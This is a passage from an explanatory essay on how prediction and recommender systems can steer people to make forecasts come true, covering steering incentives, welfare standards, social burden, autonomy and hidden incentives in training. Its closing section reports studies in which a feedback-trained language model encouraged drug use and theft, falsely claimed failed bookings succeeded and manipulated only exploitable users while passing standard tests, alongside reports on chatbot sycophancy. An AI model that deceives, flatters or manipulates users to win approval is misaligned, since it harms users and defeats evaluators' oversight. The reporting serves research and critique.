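Fast updates can also make matters worse when a forecast strongly pushes the outcome in the opposite direction. A traffic service that reports road A as clear sends drivers there, and in the next round it can confidently report that road A is busy. Tsoy and colleagues show that the forecasts with the lowest long-run error can then swing between extremes, and the traffic follows them, although a steadier flow would be better for drivers.

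These results assume that the scorer knows how people respond. In simulations, Tsoy and colleagues also tested algorithms that had to estimate this. They gave one algorithm the form of the response but not its strength. It predicted 0 or 100 percent at random for the first four rounds, estimated the response from 100 observations per round, and then used that estimate to choose its predictions. These soon settled close to the biased predictions that the formulas give.

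### Pushing people toward a prediction already made

In the examples above, the scorer can influence people only through the prediction, so the scorer has to distort it. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) considers companies that have other means, such as the notifications and feeds of an internet platform. Such a company can make an ordinary prediction and then push people toward it.

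In one invented example, a ride-sharing or social media platform wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurer. The two companies agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The platform picks a sample of drivers, predicts each one's use for the coming week and gives the predictions to the insurer. During the week, it varies the number, type and delivery of notifications to bring each driver's use closer to the prediction. It could automate this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. In this case, the reward would be higher when the gap between predicted and actual use is smaller. At the end of the week, the insurer compares the predictions with the drivers' actual use and decides whether to buy the scores.

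For an outcome measured on a continuous scale, Shmueli and Tafti show that the expected squared error after such a push is

Error = new noise + (treatment effect + bias)² + variance

The new noise is how much behavior still varies among drivers for whom the model has the same data. The treatment effect is the average change in behavior that the push causes. Bias is the true average without the push minus the model's average prediction, so it is negative when the model's predictions are too high on average. Variance is how much the predictions would vary if the platform trained the model on different samples.

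Suppose drivers of a certain type use the app for 10 minutes an hour and the model predicts 14, a bias of −4. The platform then sends enough notifications to raise their use by 4 minutes and make it more uniform.

| Part of the error | No push | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9 | 4 |
| (Treatment effect + bias)² | (0 − 4)² = 16 | (4 − 4)² = 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 5 |

The platform has made a poor model look good by making drivers more dangerous. It doesn't have to change their behavior by a precise amount, because any increase of less than 8 minutes would reduce the error, even if the noise stayed the same.

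A better model gives the platform less reason to change the average. If the bias is zero, moving the average only adds error, so the platform can gain only by making drivers more alike. If the platform trained the model on too few drivers, the predictions are unstable and most of the error comes from variance. Steering drivers toward such predictions achieves little and may make similar drivers behave differently.

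The insurer wants to avoid risky drivers, but the platform has made some drivers riskier. The insurer also pays for accuracy it won't get, because the platform will presumably stop pushing drivers after the sale, and the error will go back to 26. Shmueli and Tafti doubt that the insurer could discover this with an ordinary A/B test, which randomly assigns people to one of two versions of a service and compares the results. Random assignment would spread the drivers the platform had pushed across both groups, so the effect would cancel out in the comparison.

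Their formula doesn't cover yes-or-no outcomes, but they note that for those, the platform would push people toward whichever outcome it had predicted was more likely. The formula of Tsoy and colleagues implies the same thing and shows how far the platform would push. If the platform has predicted that 60 percent of a group will crash and 60 percent do, its squared error is 0.24. If everybody crashes, the error is 0.16. The platform's error is therefore lower when the whole group crashes than when its prediction comes true, even though its forecast is then 40 percentage points too low.

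Shmueli and Tafti don't present evidence that any platform has done this. They quote the law professor Frank Pasquale, who worried that once Facebook has made a prediction for advertisers, it has "a financial interest in making it true." The platform in their example has this interest because it sells predictions and doesn't pay for crashes. An insurer that scores its own customers would lose money by making the crashes it predicts happen, because it pays for them.

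### Scorers with little to gain

Both analyses assume that the scorer can change outcomes, but some scorers barely can. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) limits how much such a scorer could gain by steering people. A model trained in the ordinary way on data from any earlier deployment has a performative risk that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most 4LP, where P is the scorer's performative power and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a person's data change. If P is close to zero, steering can't help much, and the organization may as well just fit a model to the data it has.

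In the lending example, the gain from steering is α²s²/(1 − 2α) as long as the best prediction stays below 100 percent. Because α is squared, the gain shrinks quickly as influence weakens. The credit card experiment in Mexico suggested that raising predicted default by one point would raise actual default by about 0.13 points. At that strength, the lender would predict 85 percent repayment for the group that would otherwise repay at 80 percent, and the actual rate would rise to 80.7 percent. The lender's error would fall from 0.160 to 0.158. Courts probably have even less to gain, because risk scores seem to have little effect on judges' decisions.

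Such a small gain is also hard to detect. A lender that gave one random group of borrowers the accurate prediction and another the exaggerated one would need about 250,000 people in each group to detect it by the usual statistical standards. To learn how strongly borrowers respond to predictions, the lender could instead predict 0 percent for some and 100 percent for others, as the simulated algorithm did. Repayment rates in the two groups would differ by 13 percentage points, so fewer than 200 people in each would be enough. Once a scorer knows the response, it may not need further experiments. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows that if the response is linear and known, the scorer can use data collected before a new model is deployed to estimate the model's error after deployment.

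Tsoy and colleagues defend the straight line as an approximation to any weak response, but it fits badly where a decision changes suddenly at a cutoff. They also found that when a scorer has to estimate the base rate from a small sample, allowing for its own influence can produce a larger error than ignoring it.

Other scorers can change people's behavior but aren't judged on squared error. Lenders put profit first. Researchers often judge court tools by their AUC, which can rise while people become less predictable, as it did with the blue-haired defendants. In uplift modeling, a company predicts whom an advertisement or a discount would influence and sends it to them. Shmueli and Tafti note in a later version of their paper that the aim is to target the right people, so the company gains nothing by making a forecast look more accurate than it was.

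Finally, a scorer that cares about accuracy may still not steer, because of how it chooses its models. A lender that only refits its model to recent data would keep forecasting 80 percent in the first example, since 80 percent repay and the forecast already matches the data. Perdomo proved that algorithms that keep adjusting their forecasts until they match the observed frequencies also lead to stable models. Research on performative prediction often aims for more than stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the field as the search for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about, and an algorithm that fully succeeded would steer wherever doing so reduced the error. A company could also end up steering without using any of this theory. If it tries several models on live customers and keeps the one with the smallest error, it is selecting for low performative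 risk, and it may pick a model that steers without anyone noticing that steering is why its error was smallest.

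## Being predictable and being better off

Becoming more predictable can help or hurt a person, and so can becoming less predictable, as these invented cases show.

| | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| More predictable | A driver keeps more distance from the car ahead, and her chance of a crash in the next year falls from 6% to 4%. | A bank keeps raising a customer's credit limit, and the chance that she carries card debt into the next month rises from 70% to 98%. |
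| Less predictable | A clerk leaves a secure job for a better but riskier one, and her chance of missing a loan payment in the next year rises from 2% to 5%. | An employer replaces a worker's fixed shifts with irregular ones, and his chance of missing a loan payment in the next year rises from 5% to 25%. |

If an outcome has probability p, even a perfect forecast of p leaves an average squared error of p(1 − p). The driver's extra caution reduces this error by 0.018 and the customer's debt reduces it by 0.19, while the clerk's better job increases it by 0.028. A scorer judged only on accuracy would therefore gain more than ten times as much from the debt as from the safer driving, and would do worse when the clerk got the better job.

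### Four standards for a disputed case

It is often less clear whether someone is better off. Suppose Maria plays in a jazz band across town and drives home at 1 a.m. every Saturday. Her insurer starts charging an extra $30 a month for regular late-night driving, so she leaves the band. Her premium stays the same and her chance of a crash falls. A year later, she says she prefers quiet evenings and wouldn't go back.

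Maria is better off by measured outcomes, such as injuries and money, because she is safer and pays no more. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* defends a similar approach to public policy. Rules of thumb about good choices hold for most people, so a cafeteria that displays healthy food more prominently will probably help many customers, even if nobody can say which ones. The approach fails when something important goes unmeasured, such as what the band meant to Maria, which the insurer's records of her claims don't show.

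Judged by her preferences when the charge began, Maria is worse off, since she would rather have kept the band and the risk. It is harder to say how much she lost. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and her decision to quit suggests that the band was worth less than $30 a month to her. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that behavior alone can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are. Maria may have valued the band at $20 a month, or at $100 and overreacted to a new fee. Asking her would help, but people don't always answer honestly, and their answers can depend on the wording of the question.

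A third standard is what Maria would prefer after careful reflection. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply a version of it to nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. They want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves." Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets this to mean that the person would approve of the nudge afterward if she had all the evidence, plenty of time and no errors in her reasoning.

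It is hard to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension until a nudge leads her to pay £200. If she cares much less about her old age than about the present, her approval of the nudge may depend on whether the tester treats that attitude as a mistake. In Maria's case, the tester would have to decide whether risking a crash for music is a mistake or a matter of taste. Franklin and colleagues add that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and these people might not accept calm reflection as the standard.

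The last standard is freedom to act otherwise. Maria could have paid the $30 or looked for an insurer that didn't track late-night driving. The charge left her largely free if she could easily afford it, but not if she couldn't and every insurer charged the same. Pettigrew notes that some people would rather make their own mistakes than be nudged into a good choice, and this standard suits them. But someone can be free and still do badly. The customer with card debt may be able to close her account at any time, yet she pays interest every month.

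### When influence changes the preferences used to judge it

Maria now approves of the change, but the charge helped create the preferences by which she judges it. Pettigrew gives the example of a man who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him into adopting, he comes to love the child, and he is glad of the nudge. If only his later judgment counts, any influence is acceptable as long as the person influenced comes to approve of it.

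Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in AI systems such as assistants and recommenders. They represent a person's preferences by a reward function, which assigns a number to each of the system's actions and can be changed by those actions. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. His ratings add up to zero after two rounds and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes their total over three or more rounds will convert him, even though three exposures are worth −300 by his original preferences.

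Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. The table shows how each rule applies to Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. The system plans many rounds ahead under every rule except the one-step rule.

| Preferences that count | Does the system convert Bob? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
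| Those he has at the end | Yes | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Those he has at the start | No | Can lock in views he would have outgrown |
| Those he would have had without the system | No | Gives no credit for helping him improve on them |
| Those he has at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | No | Can rule out almost any action |
| Those he has now, looking only one step ahead | No | Can still favor clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
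| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every set he could come to have | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

Relying on someone's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that serves this ambition would encourage him to become a poet and remain one, even though he would then rate each round at −10.

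The last rule in the table requires what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here π is the system's way of acting, π₀ is doing nothing, θ is any set of preferences the person could come to have, and EU is the expected total of the ratings under those preferences. The rule allows a system to change people only if, under every such set of preferences, they would be at least as satisfied with the system as without it. The charge for late-night driving fails this test because Maria was better off without it by her original preferences.

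The rule can be too permissive as well as too strict, as another of Pettigrew's examples shows. A man rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. Becoming a parent would make him value both lives much less, at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, so the rule would permit a push toward it, even though he would end up in a life he rates at 12. Similarly, a borrower deep in debt may prefer having the card to not having it at every stage, while her view of her life as a whole gets steadily worse.

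Pettigrew would take a weighted average of the ratings of a person's earlier and later selves. If the earlier self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining childless, so the push is wrong. But with the same weights, the nudge in the first adoption example is acceptable. That man initially rates parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would rate parenthood at 128 once he had the child, so parenthood averages 38, more than the 12 for remaining childless. The nudge would be wrong only if his earlier self got more than about 97 percent of the weight. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Even so, a system that could make people delighted with whatever it steered them into would usually pass this test.

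In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) would also consult people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film, for example, but wish she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A system that gave him a taste for them would change his preferences in a way he wanted, so Ashton and Franklin object to methods that try to prevent all changes to preferences. They suggest that a recommender could ask users for consent before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content.

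On this view, Maria's case depends on whether she had wanted to become someone who stays home on Saturdays. If she had been trying to give up late nights, the charge helped her do it. If she had thought of music as part of who she was, her later contentment should count for less. Franklin and colleagues add that people care how their preferences change, and may resent a hidden influence even if they like the result. They also warn that a weak wish to be different shouldn't automatically override a strong desire.

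Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could manipulate these higher-level preferences too, though they think such preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George argued that one can still judge a person's welfare as long as the two levels don't change together. A scorer could check this only if it had recorded what people wanted to want before it began to influence them.

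### What deserving people pay for a correct score

A scoring system can also cost people money or effort without changing their preferences. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define social burden as the average cost that people who deserve a good decision would have to pay to get one:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ]

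As in the model of the driver's choice, c(x, x′) is the cost of changing one's features from x to x′. The rule f accepts a person if f(x′) = 1, and y = 1 means the person deserves to be accepted, as with a loan applicant who would repay.

Suppose a lender wants to accept people who are at least 50 percent likely to repay. Applicants can raise their apparent chance of repaying by opening credit lines they don't need, which costs them $10 per percentage point, and the loan is worth $100 to each of them. With a cutoff of 50 percent, people whose true chance is between 40 and 50 percent pay to qualify. The lender therefore raises the cutoff to 60 percent, and qualifying is now worth the expense only for people whose true chance is at least 50 percent. The lender then accepts exactly the people it wanted, but an applicant whose true chance is 52 percent has to spend $80 to qualify.

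Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, any cutoff that makes decisions more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also increases the social burden. They recommend that institutions consider cutoffs between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one. A disaster relief agency, for instance, can't let false claims use up its supplies, but the people who most need help may find it very hard to satisfy a strict rule.

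The burden can also fall more heavily on one group. If deserving people in two groups start with the same scores, but improving a score costs one group 1.5 times as much, that group's burden is 1.5 times as large, and raising the cutoff widens the gap in dollars. Groups can also start with different scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If each extra point costs everyone the same, raising the cutoff therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers.

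Accepting the same share of deserving people from each group doesn't guarantee similar burdens, as *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out. Suppose a lender accepts 80 percent of the deserving applicants in both groups. The other 20 percent miss the cutoff by 5 points in one group and by 20 in the other. If raising a score costs $10 a point, the average burden across all deserving applicants is $10 in the first group and $40 in the second.

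Social burden is an incomplete measure of welfare. It doesn't count costs to people who would default, although a bad decision can hurt them too. The model also assumes that changing one's features doesn't change the outcome, so it would count the effort of driving more carefully only as a cost, even if it prevented a crash.

### The autonomy objection

Someone could gain by all of these measures and still object to having been steered. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism* criticizes businesses that collect data on people's behavior and sell predictions of what they will do. It cites car insurance industry literature describing systems that could respond to a person's driving in real time with higher rates, curfews or engine lockdowns. In the Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff argues that competition to sell better predictions has led companies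 to intervene in behavior. She says this takes away people's "right to the future tense," the ability to imagine a future for themselves and act on it. A driver whose insurer locked her engine at midnight might have fewer crashes, but the insurer would be deciding when she could drive.

Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, bases a similar objection on the idea that autonomy requires both liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity to act intentionally). He thinks recommender systems threaten both, partly because users often have to accept a service's terms or do without it. He also cites an experiment in which predictive text made people's writing shorter, more predictable and less colorful. This is good evidence that a tool can make people more predictable as a side effect. It is less clear whether the writers lost any autonomy,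 since someone texting from a bus may be glad to write less. Varshney proposes measuring autonomy with a psychological questionnaire that covers, among other things, how far people act in line with their own values and how easily others control them.

One reply is that people need to be predictable to cooperate and plan. A lender can offer better terms to someone who reliably repays, and a family can plan around a steady income. Zuboff's own essay supports part of this reply, because she writes that uncertainty gives people a reason to make promises and contracts. She objects to "perpetual compliance with someone else's plan." A borrower who sets up automatic payments makes herself predictable to keep a promise she chose to make, while the customer whose credit limit keeps rising becomes predictable in a way that suits the bank.

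Many drivers also accept monitoring for a discount, which suggests they think it is worth the loss of privacy. This is a strong reply if refusing costs them nothing. But suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it $600 a year in claims and the other half cost it $1,000, so it charges everyone $800. It then offers the safer half a price of $600 if they agree to tracking. One of them would pay up to $250 a year to avoid being tracked, so she refuses the $200 discount. Once nearly all the other safe drivers have accepted, the insurer has to charge untracked customers almost $1,000. She then accepts, and is $50 a year worse off than before the offer. In the program that Jin and Vasserman studied, prices for unmonitored drivers did not change when the insurer introduced monitoring, so its customers had a freer choice than she does.

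Defenders of scoring can also point out that every institution shapes conduct. Carroll and colleagues mention advertising, political campaigns, therapy and education, and people welcome some of this influence. So influence alone doesn't make a scoring system objectionable. But a secret formula that sets a different price for each driver is much harder to understand or contest than a speed limit, which is public and applies to everyone on the road, and which voters can press to change. In WBUR's *'We Are No Longer The Customers'* (2019), Zuboff agrees that digital technology brings great benefits but denies that people should have to accept surveillance to get them.

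### A test for claims of benefit

Anyone who claims that a scoring system makes people better off should specify:

1. **The comparison:** what would have happened to the same people under a named alternative.
2. **The standard:** which outcomes, preferences or freedoms count, and, if preferences count, from what time.
3. **The cost:** who pays, including deserving people with bad scores, people who refuse to take part, and outsiders.

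Whether we count someone as harmed can depend on what we compare her situation with. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The paper warns against simply comparing people with how they were before, because people change anyway, often for the better. If Maria's band had been about to break up, the charge harmed her much less than it seems to have.

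In the credit card experiment in Mexico, the lowest interest rate clearly made customers better off than the highest did, judged by defaults and borrowing costs, and the bank bore the cost.

Maria's insurer could claim that she is less likely to crash than she would have been without the late-night charge. It would also have to admit that she lost something she valued at the time, while the insurer and other road users shared the benefit of her lower risk. To claim that she was better off by her own standards, it would need to know whether she already wanted to give up her late nights before it started charging for them.

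## When a system acts on the incentive to influence people

A scoring system may have an incentive to make people more predictable but never act on it, because nothing in its training leads it to. Most of the debate about when training would lead a system to do this concerns recommenders, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products each user of a website sees. A recommender can act on the same person hundreds of times a day, whereas a lender may set someone's interest rate once in several years.

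### Russell's argument about recommenders

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that recommenders on social media learn to change their users. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that showing people what already interests them isn't the best way to get clicks. A program can get more by sending each person a series of items that turns her into "somebody else who is more susceptible to clicking." His argument has four premises:

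1. The system's reward depends on clicks, or on how accurately it predicts them.
2. What the system shows people changes them.
3. Some of these changes make people easier to predict, which raises the reward.
4. The system's training can find the actions that cause these changes.

If all four are true, the system will tend to learn to change people, even though nobody designed it to.

Getting clicks is a different goal from making users predictable. Suppose a user is equally likely to want sports or politics on any given day, and clicks only if the top item matches. The recommender gets a click on half of her visits. If it changes her preferences so that she wants politics nine days in ten, it can get a click on 90 percent of her visits by always putting politics first. A user who never clicks is even more predictable, but she earns the company nothing. A system rewarded for clicks gains by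 making users predictably interested, while one rewarded only for accurate predictions would also gain by making them predictably bored.

Russell's claim that recommenders have learned to manipulate people rests on mathematical models. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he acknowledged that the data available to outsiders is suggestive but not conclusive, and said that the facts are in the social media companies' own records. He doesn't think the companies intended the manipulation, but he notes that they are under pressure not to change a program that makes them money.

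Showing that training can find the right actions is especially hard. Showing people what they already like gets a click today, while changing their tastes may take months and increase clicks only slightly. Training has to separate that small increase from the effects of everything else that makes people click more or less. This is easier for a large platform because it has more data. The lender in an earlier example needed about half a million borrowers to detect its gain from steering, but social media companies record trillions of user actions a week, according to Russell.

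The program must also get credit for clicks that come long after the item that caused them. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, explains that traditional recommenders predict what a user will like from her own history or the choices of similar users. Newer ones that use reinforcement learning can account for how an item shown today affects her interest in later ones. Facebook has experimented with using reinforcement learning to manage notifications, but outsiders can rarely tell how far into the future a commercial system optimizes.

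### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) developed a test for whether a system learns such actions in training. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behavior would improve the system's measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behavior more often than chance. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

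If some readers of a news site are easier to predict than others, the site's recommender has an incentive to drive the less predictable readers away. If training counts only the accuracy of the current prediction, this incentive is present but hidden. If training also counts later predictions, the incentive may be revealed, but the recommender still won't act on it if it can't learn which articles drive those readers away. Tsoy and colleagues' formulas for the gain from exaggerated predictions show only that an incentive is present.

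Hiding an incentive doesn't rule out the behavior it would reward. A recommender may still drive readers away by accident, but its training won't make it better at driving them away.

### Two tests of hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests in which a learner can do better by changing the data it will face later. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second doesn't vary in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both has an average total squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second has an average squared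 error of about 1.25 on the first and zero on the second, so its total error is lower even though its predictions of the first number are worse.

The other test uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
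| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Over many rounds, a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues made the learner myopic, with no credit for later rewards, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperating counts as failure because it means giving up reward now to change later conditions. A recommender would do the same if it gave up a click today to change what someone will want next month.

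Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding an outer loop, a process that selects among learners while they are still training. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the measure of success had not changed.

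This can happen without any learner planning ahead. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gains half a point once and then falls half a point behind those that keep cooperating. The outer loop can then replace it with a copy of a cooperator.

Learners sometimes failed even when the outer loop compared rewards from a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation is correlated with good conditions, and selection favors it. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without an outer loop. A myopic Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. But Krueger and colleagues had started these runs in a special way, which included giving the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the agent always learned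 to defect.

A company that tries several models on live customers and keeps the best one is also running an outer loop. If it compares the models' accuracy in the last week of a three-month trial, a model that happened to make its customers more predictable earlier in the trial has an advantage.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner gives something up to improve later conditions, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to favor the learner that made the sacrifice. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, except that with small populations and very frequent selection, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

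### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click and used its predictions to choose the top story. The researchers assumed that seeing a type of article at the top always made users more interested in that type, and that users came back more often if they liked the top story and less often if they didn't.

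These assumptions guaranteed that the users would change. The experiment tested whether they would change more when an outer loop selected networks for accuracy, and they did. Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop, but the mix of users also shifted faster, and their interests moved further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically accounted for nearly all the visits.

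Some of the extra change could have come from faster learning alone, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Users changed less with the outer loop than without it when accuracy was below 60 percent, and more when it was above. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The 60 percent threshold depends on how they set up the simulation, so a real recommender might reach that point at a much lower accuracy or never.

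Context swapping made no clear difference to how much the users changed. Each copy of the site soon had its own mix of users, so a network that suited one copy could do badly on another. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the technique wasn't appropriate in that setting. A company could keep its customer groups alike by drawing them at random from the same pool every day, but the simulation didn't test this. Other researchers propose penalizing a recommender for the changes in preference it causes.

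### Evidence from real recommenders

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tested whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder for customers to change their tastes. The study used public book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. For each category of books, the measure adds up a reader's middling scores between a time when her ratings showed unusually strong interest and a later time when they showed unusually little. If a reader goes off thrillers with scores of 4, 3 and 3 in between, her barrier is 10. If she gives just one 3 in between, her barrier is 3. A higher barrier is meant to show that she had to do more to signal that her tastes had changed.

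After allowing for how many ratings people made, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8 percent a year, or about 43 percent over the whole period. This is consistent with Amazon's recommender locking customers into their tastes, but it has many other possible explanations. The study had no comparison group of customers who didn't see recommendations. Over those 20 years, Amazon's customers, its range of books and people's rating habits could all have changed in ways that raised the barrier.

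The measure also covers only about 50,000 of roughly 15 million users, those who had rated enough books and changed their tastes enough to have a barrier. Anyone the recommender had locked in completely would be missing from the data, because their tastes would never have changed. Ratings are also only a small part of what Amazon's recommender uses, since it probably learns more from what people browse and buy. Rystrøm acknowledges that the study is not a "smoking gun."

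There is contrary evidence from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. According to Rystrøm, a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues found that the films users saw became slightly less varied over time, but the decline was smaller for users who followed the recommendations than for those who didn't. MovieLens isn't a business, so it has less reason to make its users predictable. Krueger and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 American internet users in which those who relied more on social media and search engines saw more opposing views but were also further apart politically. This is a correlation, and people with strong opinions may simply use social media more.

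Simulations can show what a recommender would learn if people responded in a certain way. Sparr's thesis describes one by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple Q-learning recommender learned to polarize its users. The simulation assumed that people become more extreme when they see opposing views, an effect that an earlier study had found on social media. Sparr also simulated recommenders rewarded for deliberately shifting users' politics, but stresses that the thesis doesn't prove that any platform is doing this.

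Together, these studies make it plausible that recommenders change people, but they provide almost no evidence that training has led a commercial recommender to systematically make people more predictable.

### Who does the optimizing in insurance, lending and courts

Russell's argument fits a recommender because the same program chooses what to show, learns from the result and can take later clicks into account. In insurance, lending and criminal justice, different people often do these jobs.

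| | Who chooses the action | Over what horizon | Who sees the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | The program, which picks each item | From the next click to months of use | The program, through later clicks |
| Car insurer | Staff, who set the formula and the prices | Months or years of premiums | The insurer, through driving data and claims |
| Lender | Staff, who set the rules for rates and credit limits | The life of a loan or card, often years | The lender, through payments and profits |
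| Court tool | A judge, who may ignore the score | One case at a time | Police and courts, through later arrests, and the developer if it studies their records |

An ordinary credit model can't act on a long-term incentive by itself, because it is fitted to past records and its training doesn't reward it for what happens after the lender uses it. But the lender can watch its customers for years and change its rules in response. The bank in the Mexican credit card experiment acted much like an outer loop when it tried several interest rates and then returned to terms that apparently earned it more. If it had instead kept the terms that made default easiest to predict, it would have been selecting for predictability.

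An insurer is in a similar position, but it pays for its customers' crashes. If it compares several scoring formulas over a few years of claims and keeps the most profitable one, it may end up with the formula that makes people drive most safely. Selecting for long-term results can therefore help people if the organization bears enough of the harm.

In the courts, nobody is well placed to make defendants behave as predicted. The judge decides whom to detain but gains nothing if the score turns out to be right, and the developer, who does gain from accuracy, doesn't make that decision. A developer could still influence defendants by accident if it tried several versions of a tool in real courts and kept the most accurate one. The arbitrary flag for blue-haired defendants would have beaten a tool that had no effect on defendants' behavior.

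If lenders let a program set each customer's interest rate and credit limit and trained it on years of results, the program would then have an incentive to choose terms for their long-term effects, as a recommender does with what it shows.

### Language models and user approval

Developers train the language models that write chatbots' replies partly on people's ratings of those replies, so the models are rewarded for winning approval rather than for accurately predicting what users will do. A version of Russell's argument still applies, because any system meant to satisfy people's preferences could do so by changing them, as he warned in the World Economic Forum interview.

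In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training a language model on user feedback can teach it harmful ways to win approval. They took a small, safety-trained model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement. It also told users that it had booked their trips when the bookings had failed. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies about bookings stopped, but the model began talking users out of traveling.

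In one version, only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from clues about their personalities and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores barely changed on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

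Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in the experiment and deliberately made some of them easy to exploit. The experiment therefore shows that training can lead a model to manipulate users when manipulation is rewarded, but not how often it would be rewarded with real users. The models were also tiny by today's standards.

Real feedback had a milder effect at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated the model behind ChatGPT and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The model became too agreeable. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A model can win approval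 by flattering users without changing them, so the episode supports only part of Russell's argument.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for more serious influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers. Automated classifiers flagged conversations that could give users false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a high potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

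In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. Training on user ratings or on the model's scores could therefore encourage this kind of influence.

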